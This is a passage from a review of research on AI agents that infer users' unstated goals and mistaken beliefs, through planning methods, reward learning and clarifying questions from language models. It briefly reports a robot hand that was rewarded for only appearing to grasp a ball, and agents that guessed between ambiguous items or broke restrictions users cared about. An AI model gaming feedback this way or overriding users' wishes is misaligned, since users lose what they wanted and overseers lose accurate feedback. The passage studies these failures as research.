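The result depends on the probabilities of the answers, which don't appear in the proof sketch. In their work on finding a safe policy, Zhang and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a robot has two routes to a switch. Both routes change one feature of the house, and each route also changes one that the other doesn't. The shared feature corresponds to the gate, because the robot can't do the job if the user objects to changing it.

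Applied to the tourist, their numbers give a 10% chance that the gate matters and a 90% chance for each of the bridge and the square. Starting with the gate then takes 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the bridge takes only 2.09, because the tourist probably wants both the bridge and the square, and two yes answers are enough to show that no trip is suitable.

The rule is safe when every candidate has an even chance of mattering, or more generally when each unreachable candidate is at least as likely to matter as every reachable one. But people often care more about a famous square than about a park gate. Tulli and colleagues' general definition of the best question allows these probabilities to differ, while the query MDP in the 2025 version fixes them all at one half. The agent has no plan from the user that would help it estimate them better.

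Zhang and colleagues also reduced the computation. In a house with 14 carpets the robot might dirty, finding the exact best question took about 41 seconds each time. Their faster methods score each question by how much progress it is likely to make towards either ending, and need almost as few questions as the exact method. Tulli and colleagues leave approximate methods to future work.

### Tests on small grids

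Tulli and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of grid. Maze has random obstacles, Four Rooms has walls with doorways, Puddle adds penalties for crossing puddles, and Rocks adds valuable and dangerous rocks. In the main tests, the agent had 20 candidate models, each with different obstacles, and 10% of the squares were blocked. The researchers ran each configuration three times and compared the method with asking about every bottleneck. The table shows the average number of questions for the method, then the number for asking about every bottleneck.

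| Domain | 4×4 grid | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2.6, 3.9 | 3.8, 6.8 | 3.2, 11.6 |
| Four Rooms | 2.0, 3.7 | 3.2, 3.7 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Puddle | 3.3, 4.8 | 4.3, 7.7 | 3.2, 11.6 |
| Rocks | 2.5, 4.8 | 4.1, 6.9 | 3.2, 11.6 |

In the reported results, the method asked 22% to 41% fewer questions on the 4×4 grids and about 72% fewer on the 8×8 grids, except in Four Rooms, where it saved none at the largest size. The larger savings on larger grids fit the theory, since a longer list gives the agent more questions to avoid, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests.

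Puddles and rocks change the rewards but not where the robot can go, so they can't create or remove bottlenecks. That probably explains why three domains have identical results on the 8×8 grids, and the 3.2 against 11.6 may be one result listed three times. Three runs is also very few. None of the 8×8 averages could come from three whole numbers, so they must combine more runs in a way the paper doesn't describe.

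The figures have other problems. For Four Rooms on the 4×4 grids, the published table gives a reduction of exactly 0% next to averages of 2.0 and 3.7 questions, which can't both be right. The text also cites p-values as evidence of fewer questions on those grids, but the same p-values appear on a chart of running times. On the 8×8 grids, asking everything takes exactly twice as many questions as the listed number of human bottlenecks. If the program counted every question twice for both methods, the percentage saved would be correct, but the real numbers of questions would be half those reported.

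The method was also slow. Pruning the list took 308 to 325 seconds on a server with 64 processor cores, and this was for 8×8 grids, which have far fewer squares than a city has places. More obstacles slowed the method even on smaller problems. Finding the bottlenecks took under two seconds with ten candidate models and 10% of the squares blocked, but 27.4 seconds in Maze with 15% blocked.

### Which robot people would buy

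The 2025 version of *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* had no human participants, but the conference version, published in March 2026, adds a study of 54 people recruited online. In one scenario, participants wanted to visit a museum and pass the port on the way. They believed every route passed the port because they had to take a ferry. In the other, they wanted coffee made from dark roast beans and believed the robot couldn't reach the light roast. They watched one robot ask about every possible location or action and another ask a single question about the critical bottleneck. They then watched each robot do the task and chose which one they would buy.

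Participants preferred the robot that asked one question by 37 to 17. The preference was clearer in the museum scenario, where the other robot asked 22 questions, than in the coffee scenario, where it asked five. This is decent evidence that most people dislike long lists of questions, although almost a third of the participants chose the robot that asked about everything. The method identified the bottleneck for the single question, but the researchers designed each scenario around a wrong belief of this kind, so this was an easy test of how well the method finds the right question.

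Only 68.1% of the participants' own answers matched the best way of carrying out the task. Tulli and colleagues take the mismatches as a sign that people's assumptions differ from the robot's. If some participants were instead wrong about what their own goal required, the agent can't assume that the user's answers are always correct.

### The price of a wider set

Tulli and colleagues argue in the 2025 version that a candidate set is always available, because the agent can include every possible way the actions might work. That is true, but such a set contains no information about the user. For any place in the city, someone could believe that the only way to the museum runs through it. Every state is then a bottleneck in at least one candidate model, so the agent starts with every place on the map as a possible bottleneck, just as it would if it ignored mental models.

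There are also too many possible models to consider each one. Even a 4×4 grid allows up to 2²⁵⁶ maps, or about 10⁷⁷. If the user can be wrong only about which neighbouring squares connect, the 24 possible connections still allow about 17 million maps.

When every state on the map is on its list, the agent will usually have to ask many questions. If it can visit every state in one trip, it asks nothing and takes the tourist past every car park and street corner in the city before they reach the museum. The method ranks this as the best possible result because it compares trip lengths only when the number of questions is equal.

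A moderately wide set has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the agent knows which road the tourist has in mind, and that road has four landmarks. The agent then has four candidates. If the tourist could have any one of ten such roads in mind, the agent has 40 candidates, and at least 36 of them are irrelevant. The wider set keeps the agent from guessing the wrong road, but it leads to extra questions or detours.

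A model in which the user knows fewer routes can cover models in which they know more, because knowing another route can remove bottlenecks but never create them. If the agent doesn't know whether the tourist has heard of the ferry, and the tourist could reach the museum without it, the model without the ferry covers both cases. The dangerous mistake is to credit the user with too much knowledge. If every candidate model wrongly includes the metro, the city centre is no longer a bottleneck, and the agent misses the wish without any sign of it, just as it missed the dirty cup.

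The conference version adds that an agent can learn a smaller set, citing *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* by Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati. But that paper begins with a set the agent has already learned. In its example, a search-and-rescue robot is unsure about four of its human commander's beliefs, such as whether she thinks a certain path is blocked, which gives 2⁴ = 16 candidate models. The robot looks for one explanation of its plan that works for all sixteen, and ends up telling the commander something she already knows. The explanation is guaranteed to work only if her real beliefs are among the sixteen.

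Tulli and colleagues don't measure this trade-off. They report that cutting the number of candidate models from ten to five roughly halved the time needed to find the bottlenecks, but they don't report how the number of questions changed or test a user whose beliefs are outside the set. A set small enough to save questions has to leave some beliefs out, and the agent needs evidence about the user to know which it can safely omit.

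## Learning the mental model from behaviour or by asking about it

An agent can find out what a user believes by watching what they do or by asking them. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that an agent could first learn the user's mental model and then use it to interpret their reward function. Learning the model from behaviour is difficult because people act on their beliefs and goals together, and the agent may know neither.

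### Two doors

Suppose there are two doors, one to room A and one to room B, and a user opens the left one for a robot and walks away. Either the user wants the robot in room A and believes A is on the left, or they want it in room B and believe B is on the left. The robot knows that A is on the left, so it should go through the open door if the user wants it in A and the other door if they want it in B.

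The standard way to weigh such explanations is

P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(goal) × P(belief) × P(action | goal, belief).

Suppose the two goals are equally likely, and the agent is 90% sure that the user knows the layout. Wanting A then scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and wanting B scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The odds are 9 to 1 in favour of A, so the robot should go in. These odds come entirely from what the agent already assumed about whether the user knows the layout.

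If the agent thinks the user is as likely to have the rooms swapped as not, both explanations score 0.25. The scores stay equal even if the user opens the left door every morning for a year, because both explanations predict this equally well. Assuming that the user is noisily rational doesn't help, since both kinds of user would slip equally often. Further observation helps only if the user does something that one explanation predicts better than the other. For example, a user who looks through the left door, sees room A and turns back probably wanted B.

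The agent can resolve this ambiguity with one question, about either the user's goal ("Which room should I go to?") or their belief ("Which room do you think is on the left?"). Since the agent knows which door the user chose, it can infer the other from the answer.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) extends the formula to a series of actions, during which the person's beliefs can change. The program lists every combination of goal and starting state and adjusts each one's weight after every action. But it assumes that the person has perfect knowledge of their surroundings, which rules out mistakes like swapping the rooms.

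### How much a belief changes feedback

A randomised experiment with 211 people suggests that mistaken beliefs can change feedback considerably. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) asked participants to help an elf reach a cookie without falling into holes. Everyone had the same goal, but the researchers told some that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. Participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn from the result.

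Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a path along the edge. They then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging a planned route to correct it, and placing obstacles to stop the elf and make it replan. People told that the ground was stable favoured routes closer to the best ones for stable ground. The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from, say, comparisons to corrections probably wouldn't solve the problem.

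The experiment also indicates roughly how much a single question about beliefs can reveal. The change in the slipping rating accounted for about 56% of the instruction's effect on feedback when the pictures showed dry grass, and about 33% when they showed ice and snow. The rest may come from beliefs that one five-point rating didn't measure, or from participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The instructions described the ground without telling people which route to choose, which should have reduced the second problem but may not have removed it.

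Nearly all the participants had links to one university, and the instructions were blunt, so the size of the effect may be different for subtler mistakes. But an agent that treated this feedback only as a statement of preference would conclude that the two groups wanted different things.

### Learning beliefs when the goals are known

The two-door problem becomes easier if the agent knows what the user wanted on some earlier occasion. If they wanted A and opened the left door, they believed A was on the left. The agent can then use that belief to interpret later choices, as long as the belief hasn't changed.

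Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this into a general method. They give the agent training tasks with known rewards and assume that the user is noisily rational given their beliefs about what each action does. The value the user sees in action a from state s is

Q(s, a) = the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) over the next states s′ that the user expects,

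where R is the known reward and V is the value the user sees in continuing from s′. The agent searches for beliefs about the next states that make the user's recorded actions as likely as possible. It then keeps those beliefs fixed while it works out what the user wants in new tasks.

Many sets of beliefs can explain the same actions. If the agent watches a user press "left" on the way to one target, it could conclude that the user thinks "left" jumps straight to the target from anywhere. Reddy and colleagues rule out this explanation by training on several targets, because the same button can't jump to all of them. They also try assuming that the user expects only results that some real action could produce, so the user may confuse the buttons but doesn't expect any of them to jump straight to the target.

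The test used a 7 × 7 grid and simulated users who had the four direction buttons mixed up, with 1,000 demonstrations per training task. The inferred beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks. The method did much better when the user had the same mix-up everywhere than when it changed from square to square. Assuming that the user had only confused the buttons helped in the first case but had mixed effects in the second.

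Learning the beliefs first also let the agent recover accurate rewards from users who pressed the wrong buttons. A method that tried to learn the rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues say their method could in principle work without known rewards, but that the correct beliefs are then usually too difficult to learn.

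They also tried the method on twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. Players tended to crash, and their actions made more sense if they believed the game ran more slowly than it did. The assistance program inferred where each player expected a control to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually bring it closest to that point. Like the tea robot, it used a different method to try to produce the outcome the user expected, and it didn't need information about where the player wanted to land.

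With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This is good evidence that the inferred model was useful, but weaker evidence that the players held those beliefs. Someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly may also play as if the game were slower. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which could make landing easier whatever the player believed.

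The program used data from earlier players to help each new one, and a later check of each player's own data gave the same model. This is encouraging for an agent with a new user, since people may share many of their mistakes. However, the program chose from only 100 versions of the game's physics, so small differences between players may not have shown up.

### Learning beliefs and goals from ratings

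An agent that doesn't know any of the user's goals has to infer beliefs and goals together. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, do this from ratings of a robot's behaviour. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner avoids the living room because it gets stuck on slippery hardwood. A user who doesn't know this gives it a low rating for leaving the floor dirty.

Gong and Zhang assume that the user compares each of the robot's actions with what they expected it to do. If π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the user gives to the robot's i-th action, the predicted rating for n actions is

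highest rating × (π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ))^(1/n).

For example, if the highest rating is 10 and the user gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to the robot's two actions, the predicted rating is 10 × √0.36 = 6. The agent looks for rewards and beliefs that together predict the ratings well. It must start with a correct model of its actions' effects and a list of the features of the world the user might care about.

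The simulated users judged a robot on a 7 × 7 grid, with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. One user thought "up" and "down" were reversed, and the other thought all four directions were rotated. The table shows how far the learned rewards were from the true ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Up and down reversed | Directions rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's method | 12.17 | 12.61 |
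| Rival method that learns both | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| Gong and Zhang's method, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Standard method, assuming correct beliefs | 23.32 | 28.02 |

In the reversed case, the methods that assumed correct beliefs learned roughly the opposite of what the user wanted.

It's surprising that ratings could separate the explanations, because the reversed case is much like the two doors. A user who wants the robot in the top corner but thinks the buttons are reversed will tend to favour "down", and so will a user who understands the buttons and wants the robot in the bottom corner. The two users differ mainly in how strongly they favour it on each square, because a nearby reward has more influence than a distant one. The method therefore needs ratings that follow the formula closely, or a **prior** (its starting assumptions about what is likely) that favours the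 right answer. Simulated ratings follow the formula by design, apart from random noise, but people's ratings may not.

Gong and Zhang acknowledge that the solution isn't unique and that having to learn the user's beliefs makes this worse. They rely on assumptions about the form of the probability distributions, but don't test how much the results depend on the prior.

They also ran a study with 24 usable participants, half of whom rated a wheeled robot and half a humanoid one. The robot had to fetch coffee, sometimes in the rain, and holding an umbrella could make it spill the coffee. Before seeing any behaviour, participants answered one question about their beliefs (the risk of spilling) and one about their preferences (how much they minded the robot getting wet). On a five-point scale, the average answers about spilling were 2.92 for the wheeled robot and 3.58 for the humanoid, although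 the researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill. The average answers about getting wet were 2.83 and 3.67.

From the ratings, the method inferred both differences in the right direction, while the version that assumed participants' beliefs were correct got the difference in preferences backwards. This result is useful, though the sample was small. It is also a good case for asking people directly, because the researchers checked the inferences against participants' answers to two short questions. Those answers had already revealed the differences that the algorithm was meant to infer from seven ratings per person.

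### Why behaviour isn't enough

So far, the agent has at least known roughly how the user turns beliefs and goals into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an agent that doesn't know this either. They divide behaviour into a reward function and a planner, whatever process the person uses to turn rewards into actions. They prove that behaviour alone can't determine both.

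A user who opens the left door every morning may want what is behind it and be good at getting what they want. They may want to avoid it but always choose the worst option. Or they may want nothing in particular and open the left door out of habit. One can construct explanations like these for any behaviour, however complicated, and they all fit it perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because absurd explanations can be about as simple as the true one. "This person always does exactly what they want" is simpler than a long list of human biases, but it turns every mistake into a preference. To rule out such explanations, the agent needs assumptions about how behaviour relates to what people want, and it can't get these just by watching.

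Gong and Zhang reply that the result depends on the planner being unknown. They assume a particular planner, so the agent can't explain behaviour by inventing a strange way of choosing. This is a fair answer to the theorem, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity between beliefs and goals. In the two-door example, the odds are still even although the agent knows that the user chooses sensibly.

By default, the theorem also applies to questions, because an answer is a kind of behaviour. A user who always did the opposite of what they wanted would say "yes" when they meant "no". The oracle assumption rules this out, as assuming a suitable planner would. It's more believable, though, since people are usually better at answering a clear question about what they want than at choosing the best route through a maze.

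*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah et al., 2019) tested whether an agent could learn the planner from data anyway. Rohin Shah later told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2020) that existing methods assumed people were optimal, which was clearly false, and that specifying every human bias by hand seemed difficult. So he and his colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person planned.

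To make this work, they had to assume that the person planned in the same way across many tasks. They also had to assume either that the agent had some tasks with known rewards, as in Reddy and colleagues' method, or that the person's planning was close to optimal. In the second case, the network started out as a good planner and then adjusted to the person's behaviour.

The researchers scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect using the rewards that method inferred. The results were mixed. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less well than an exact algorithm, and this did more harm than a wrong assumption about the bias. They concluded that agents would need a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in what researchers know about human biases.

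### Asking what the user believes

In *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning*, Grover, Smith and Kambhampati (2020) have the agent ask about the mental model itself. Their example is the Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. A worker used to an older robot may not know about either requirement. The worker's mental model could include or omit each one, so there are 2² = 4 candidate models.

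Grover and colleagues don't expect most people to think in terms of preconditions, so the agent asks the person how they would solve a small planning problem, such as getting the robot from room A to room B. Someone who answers "move it" doesn't think the robot has to tuck or crouch first.

Other answers may be ambiguous. In the paper's description of the robot, tucking its arm also makes it crouch. A worker who thinks the robot must tuck its arm and crouch before moving could therefore give the same shortest plan, "tuck, then move", as one who thinks it only has to tuck its arm. Grover and colleagues deal with such cases by testing one belief at a time. The agent says that the robot is already crouching in room A and asks whether it could move straight to room B. If the worker says no, they must believe that it has to tuck its arm first.

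Asking about n uncertain beliefs one at a time takes n questions. Sometimes each combination of several beliefs leads to a different plan, so the agent can test them all with one question by asking for a whole plan. In tests on four standard planning domains, this saved less than one question on average. Four uncertain beliefs took 3.7 or 3.8 questions, and ten took about 9.4. This is roughly what one would expect, because ten independent yes-or-no beliefs allow 1,024 models, and telling them all apart takes at least ten yes-or-no answers.

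The tests used a standard planning model in place of a person, so they don't show whether people can answer the questions reliably. The agent must also know in advance which beliefs are uncertain, and the user's real mental model must be among the candidates. The methods in this section all need a good deal of information before they start:

| Method | Evidence | What the agent must already know or assume |
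|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Actions | Goals in the training tasks, the real effects of actions, and near-optimal choices given the user's beliefs |
| Gong and Zhang | Ratings | The real effects of actions, what the user might care about, how they form ratings, and a prior |
| Shah and colleagues | Actions | The same way of planning across tasks, plus known rewards in some tasks or near-optimal planning |
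| Grover and colleagues | Answers | Which beliefs are uncertain, a candidate set that contains the real model, and optimal planning |

For a single job, learning the whole mental model first may not be worth the questions. In Grover and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, learning eight uncertain beliefs took 7.4 questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan's Blocksworld problems had only three to eight candidate fluents, so their agent could have asked about every possible wish with about as many questions. Learning the beliefs is more useful if the agent will work for the same user many times, because a belief about what the agent can do affects every job.

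The agent needs to know only the user beliefs that would change its list of possible wishes. Once it has thought of the dirty cup, for example, it might as well ask directly whether the user wants a clean one, rather than ask, "Do you expect me to wash the cup?"

Questions about beliefs have a clearer advantage when the agent hasn't thought of the cup. The agent can ask, "What will the kitchen look like when I've finished?" Unlike with an open question about goals, the user only has to describe what they have already imagined. They may leave out things that seem too obvious to mention, but if they mention a clean cup, the agent learns of a wish it would otherwise have missed.

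### When the beliefs are known but the goal isn't

Even a perfect mental model may not be enough to work out what the user wants. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study this problem for people who supervise AI systems they can't fully check. They mention an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball. On video, the hand sometimes looked as if it was holding the ball, so people rewarded it for hovering. If the agent knew that the people believed it had grasped the ball, it could treat their approval as approval of grasping.

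Lang and Forré describe outcomes by **features**, such as "the hand is holding the ball", and give each feature a value to the person. The person's feedback on what they see is then

feedback = the sum, over all features, of how much of the feature they believe is present × its value to them.

The true value of what happened has the same form, with the real amount of each feature in place of the believed amount. The agent knows the feedback, the believed amounts and the real amounts, and has to find the values.

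Suppose the user believes the robot always washes the cup, and rates two cups of tea without noticing that both cups are dirty:

| What the robot makes | What the user believes is present | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tea from poor leaves | Tea, a clean cup | 5 |
| Tea from good leaves | Tea, a clean cup, good leaves | 8 |

The agent can tell that good leaves are worth 3. It also knows that tea and a clean cup are worth 5 together, but not how the 5 divides between them. Good tea in a dirty cup is really worth 8 if tea is worth 5 and a clean cup nothing, but only 4 if tea is worth 1 and a clean cup 4. More ratings of the same kind won't help, because the user always believes that the tea comes in a clean cup.

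This is what Lang and Forré call the **ambiguity**. In their notation it is

Λ(ker(ℰ) ∩ 𝒱),

where 𝒱 contains the feature values the agent considers possible, ℰ turns values into feedback, and Λ turns them into the true worth of each outcome. The kernel, ker(ℰ), contains every change to the values that leaves all the feedback the same. Here, the agent could add 1 to the value of tea and subtract 1 from the value of the cup without changing either rating. The ambiguity is the effect such changes have on what outcomes are really worth.

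A belief model is **complete** if it leaves no ambiguity. It is sure to be complete if the agent can write the real features of every possible outcome as a weighted sum of the feature combinations the user has believed to be present. In the kitchen, the agent could show the user good tea in a visibly dirty cup. If they rate it 4, then tea is worth 4 and a clean cup 1. The agent could also ask whether they would mind a dirty cup, which likewise brings up a combination they hadn't considered.

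Lang and Forré don't think anyone can specify a person's beliefs exactly, since nobody has a full list of the features people use. They therefore say that one belief model **covers** another if it can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the other allows. If the covering model is also complete, the agent can use it in place of the person's real one.

For example, suppose the user thinks only about how "nice" the tea is, and this depends equally on the leaves and the cup. The agent has no feature for niceness, but it has one for good leaves and one for a clean cup. If niceness is worth 6 to the user, the agent can give each of its two features a value of 3 and get the same total every time. More generally, the agent's model covers the user's if the agent can calculate the user's features as weighted sums of its own, both for what really happens and for what the user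 believes happened.

The agent therefore doesn't need to use the user's concepts, and its model can include features the user never thinks about. But it still has to be right about the beliefs that matter. If it assumes the user noticed the dirty cup when they didn't, it will calculate the wrong niceness, and its model won't cover the user's model.

A more detailed model can also require more feedback. If niceness is all that matters to the user, one rating is enough to find its value. An agent that treats the leaves and the cup as separate unknowns needs two ratings, and the user's beliefs about the leaves and the cup must differ from one rating to the other. One rating can still be enough if the agent already knows how the two values are related, for example that they are equal.

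Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from foundation models, which are large AI systems trained on broad data, such as language models. Researchers have found ways to translate language models' internal activity into features people can understand, using the kind of weighted sums that covering requires. A foundation model might therefore already contain the components of many users' concepts. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper is theoretical and doesn't test it with an experiment. The agent would still need to estimate what a particular user believed about each outcome, and a model with thousands of internal features could need a lot of feedback to become complete.

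## Language models as questioners

The agents described so far work from formal descriptions of actions and states, which few users could write. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can read an ordinary request and ask a question in ordinary words. It might also be able to find the goals that a user's mistaken beliefs have hidden, as Mechergui and Sreedharan's planning agent does with formulas. Sikes and Sreedharan tested this by giving language models the agent's problem, the user's mistaken version of it and the user's plan, and asking them for the hidden goals.

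### Five hundred problems with a mistaken starting point

Sikes and Sreedharan generated 100 problems in each of five standard planning domains. Three of the domains (Blocksworld, Driverlog and Rovers) also appear in Mechergui and Sreedharan's tests. The other two are Childsnack, which involves serving sandwiches to children, and Satellite, which involves taking images from space.

The true goal of each problem has two to six fluents. The researchers deleted some of them at random to make the specified goal, so the agent typically knows about two of the four or five. They then added two to four false facts to the user's beliefs about the starting state. In the kitchen, for example, the user might think the ladder is already next to the cupboard. The researchers kept a problem only if the false facts made the user's plan shorter and the plan failed in the agent model.

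The user and the agent agree about what every action does, so a user in these problems can be wrong about where the ladder is, but not about whether the robot can climb it. Some of the false beliefs may also be very odd, because the researchers describe adding facts but not removing the ones they contradict. A user could believe, for example, that a truck is in two places at once.

The user's plan is the shortest one that achieves the true goal in the mental model, so every step has a purpose. If the plan ends with the robot picking up a block, the user probably wants the robot to be holding it. An answer counted as fully correct only if it listed every goal and nothing else. This standard is sensible because an answer that only repeated the two known goals would already contain half of the four.

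In the first experiment, the researchers used two prompts to ask four models directly what the user's goals were. In Prompt 1, they warned the models that the user's goals might differ from the specified ones. In Prompt 2, they told the models that the specified goals were only some of the user's goals. No model asked a question. Sikes and Sreedharan expected this result, which was very likely because the prompts required a final answer in a set format and nobody was there to reply.

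The second experiment had three steps:

1. The model received the same material and suggested questions for the user.
2. Another language model, DeepSeek, received the true goal and answered the questions.
3. The original model received Prompt 1 or Prompt 2 again with DeepSeek's answers added. Sikes and Sreedharan call these versions Prompts 5.1 and 5.2.

Gemma asked about two questions per problem, Qwen four and Mistral six. Most of the questions came from comparing the user's plan with the specified goal. In one Rovers problem, the model asked whether the user wanted an image of a particular target, because the plan included calibrating for it. The planning agent's question about the ladder also comes from something in the user's plan that the request doesn't mention.

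### More goals found, and more invented

The table compares Prompt 1 with Prompt 5.1, which has the same wording plus the answers. "Invented goals" is the share of answers that included at least one goal the user didn't have.

| Domain | Gemma, fully correct | Gemma, invented goals | Qwen, fully correct | Qwen, invented goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% → 42% | 19% → 38% | 19% → 27% | 25% → 38% |
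| Childsnack | 20% → 18% | 19% → 39% | 24% → 13% | 12% → 51% |
| Driverlog | 31% → 32% | 7% → 23% | 39% → 31% | 7% → 41% |
| Rovers | 22% → 21% | 22% → 44% | 52% → 37% | 5% → 34% |
| Satellite | 4% → 8% | 17% → 21% | 12% → 11% | 5% → 19% |

Asking questions helped Gemma a lot in Blocksworld and made little difference to its scores elsewhere. Qwen improved in Blocksworld but got worse in the other four domains. Both models invented goals more often in every domain.

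The two models seem to have had different problems. Gemma found a larger share of the hidden goals in all five domains once it had the answers to its questions. In Blocksworld, the share rose from 33% to 66%, but in Childsnack and Rovers the goals it invented cancelled out the improvement. Qwen had already found more of the hidden goals than Gemma had from the plan alone, with 75% in Rovers. After asking questions, it found slightly fewer in four of the five domains and added more wrong goals.

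The prompt's wording also matters. With Prompt 2, the answers improved Gemma's score in every domain, including a rise from 11% to 47% in Blocksworld, and improved Qwen's in three out of five. But both models had scored lower with Prompt 2 when they asked no questions, so they had more room to improve. Qwen's best average over the five domains was still 29%, with Prompt 1 and no questions.

### A user who knows only the goals

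DeepSeek was a strange stand-in for a user because its prompt contained the true goal and the questions, but not the user's plan or false beliefs. When a model asked why the plan included a certain step, DeepSeek had to make up a reason. In one answer, it claimed that holding a block would let the robot move other blocks freely.

DeepSeek also often listed the user's goals outright. Sikes and Sreedharan acknowledge that this may have partly defeated the purpose, because the model could then copy the goals instead of working them out. They don't report how often DeepSeek did this. Gemma still missed about a third of the hidden goals in Blocksworld, so either many answers left goals out or Gemma failed to use what it was given.

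Some answers were true but misleading. DeepSeek, which had the full list of goals, sometimes replied that the user had no goals beyond those on the list. The model asking the question had only the short list and could easily conclude that nothing was missing. The oracle in the planning work avoids this problem because it answers yes or no about one named fluent at a time.

Many runs also failed to finish because of the 20-minute limit or the amount of text. Llama completed only 34 of the 500 problems with Prompt 1, and Mistral completed enough for a useful comparison only in Blocksworld. Gemma completed 417 problems with Prompt 1 and 385 with Prompt 5.1, so the two percentages for a domain don't always cover the same problems. This difference can't explain Gemma's rise in Blocksworld from about 12 correct answers to 39. Qwen's fall in Rovers, from about 34 correct answers to 24, is less certain.

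The tested models have between 24 and 70 billion parameters, and anyone can download and run them. They are much less capable than the leading commercial systems, which Sikes and Sreedharan plan to test next. The researchers also plan to replace the names of objects and actions with arbitrary strings, which should show how much the models rely on the meanings of those names.

A more serious gap is that every language model received the user's mental model in every condition, so the results can't show whether knowing the user's beliefs helped. The researchers could give some models only the request and the plan, leaving out the user's version of the starting state, and compare the questions and answers. They could also run Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm on the same problems, which would show whether a language model asks better questions than a program that simulates the plan exactly.

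### How often current systems ask

Tests that let the agent choose whether to ask questions give better evidence of how often language models ask them. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 leading models of the time in conversations with simulated users who had hidden preferences about how an answer should be explained. The models could take up to five turns but asked an average of 1.42 questions. In 29.0% of cases, an answer tailored to the user fitted their preferences less well than a generic one.

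Newer systems still ask few questions. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on tasks in a web browser. A language model playing the user rewrote most of the requests in that person's own words, and the agent could ask up to five questions per task. The models asked 609 questions across 3,330 runs, and only 24% of them were about a requirement the user had left out. The rewritten requests reduced average task completion from 0.689 to 0.441, and making GPT-6 Astra ask a question wasn't enough to recover the loss. In about 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user raised but still got a requirement wrong, so many of the failures had causes other than not asking questions.

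An agent can also succeed by guessing. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes 28 tasks in which the agent needs clarification to know which item on a website the user means. Four models succeeded in 78 of 112 runs. In 69 of those 78, the agent chose an item while at least two still fitted the request, and in only three the agent had received a reply that made clear which item the user meant. A test that checks only the final result counts these guesses as full successes.

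What prompts an agent to ask may matter more than how often it asks. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred different parts of the instructions for 48 computer tasks and tested five models in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it sees. When the goal was unclear, task completion fell by 57.2 percentage points. When a restriction was unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the restriction fell by 73.0 points. In these cases, the agents often finished the task but broke a rule the user cared about.

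The agents in these tests received no replies. To estimate the effect of replying, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked something and replaced its result with the average result for full instructions. They estimated that replies would have fixed much of the unfinished work but left most of the broken restrictions, probably because the agents asked when they were stuck. An unstated wish usually doesn't stop an agent from working, so an agent that asks only when stuck won't discover it. The planning agent, by contrast, may ask even when it could easily carry out the request. Huang and colleagues also found that the rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models, so a developer may be able to change it without training a new model.

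Evidence from real use is more favourable, at least for programming. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code. On complex tasks, the agent stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic reports that interventions among its internal users fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. As people step in less, they have fewer chances to correct a wrong assumption, so the agent's questions matter more. But how often the agent asks doesn't show whether its questions uncover wishes the user left out.

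Telling an agent to ask more questions has limited value. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studies agents that turn requests into database queries and finds that they often stop asking before resolving every ambiguity. Most questions addressed a real ambiguity when there were two per request, but with ten, an average of 4.8 did, 2.9 were unimportant, and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), allowing a moderate number of questions raised the average success rate from about 15% to over 21%, but allowing more than 16 brought no further improvement.

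Training can make agents ask more often. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. It correctly judged whether clarification was needed for 83.95% of all instructions, vague and complete. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed considerably in how accurately they judged this, because an agent can score well on vague instructions by asking about everything.

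### Valuing a question before asking it

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use value of information to decide both what to ask and whether to ask at all. Their method, REVOIR, needs no extra training. In its question-answering version, it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes five hypotheses about what the user wants and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing by the total turns the scores into weights.
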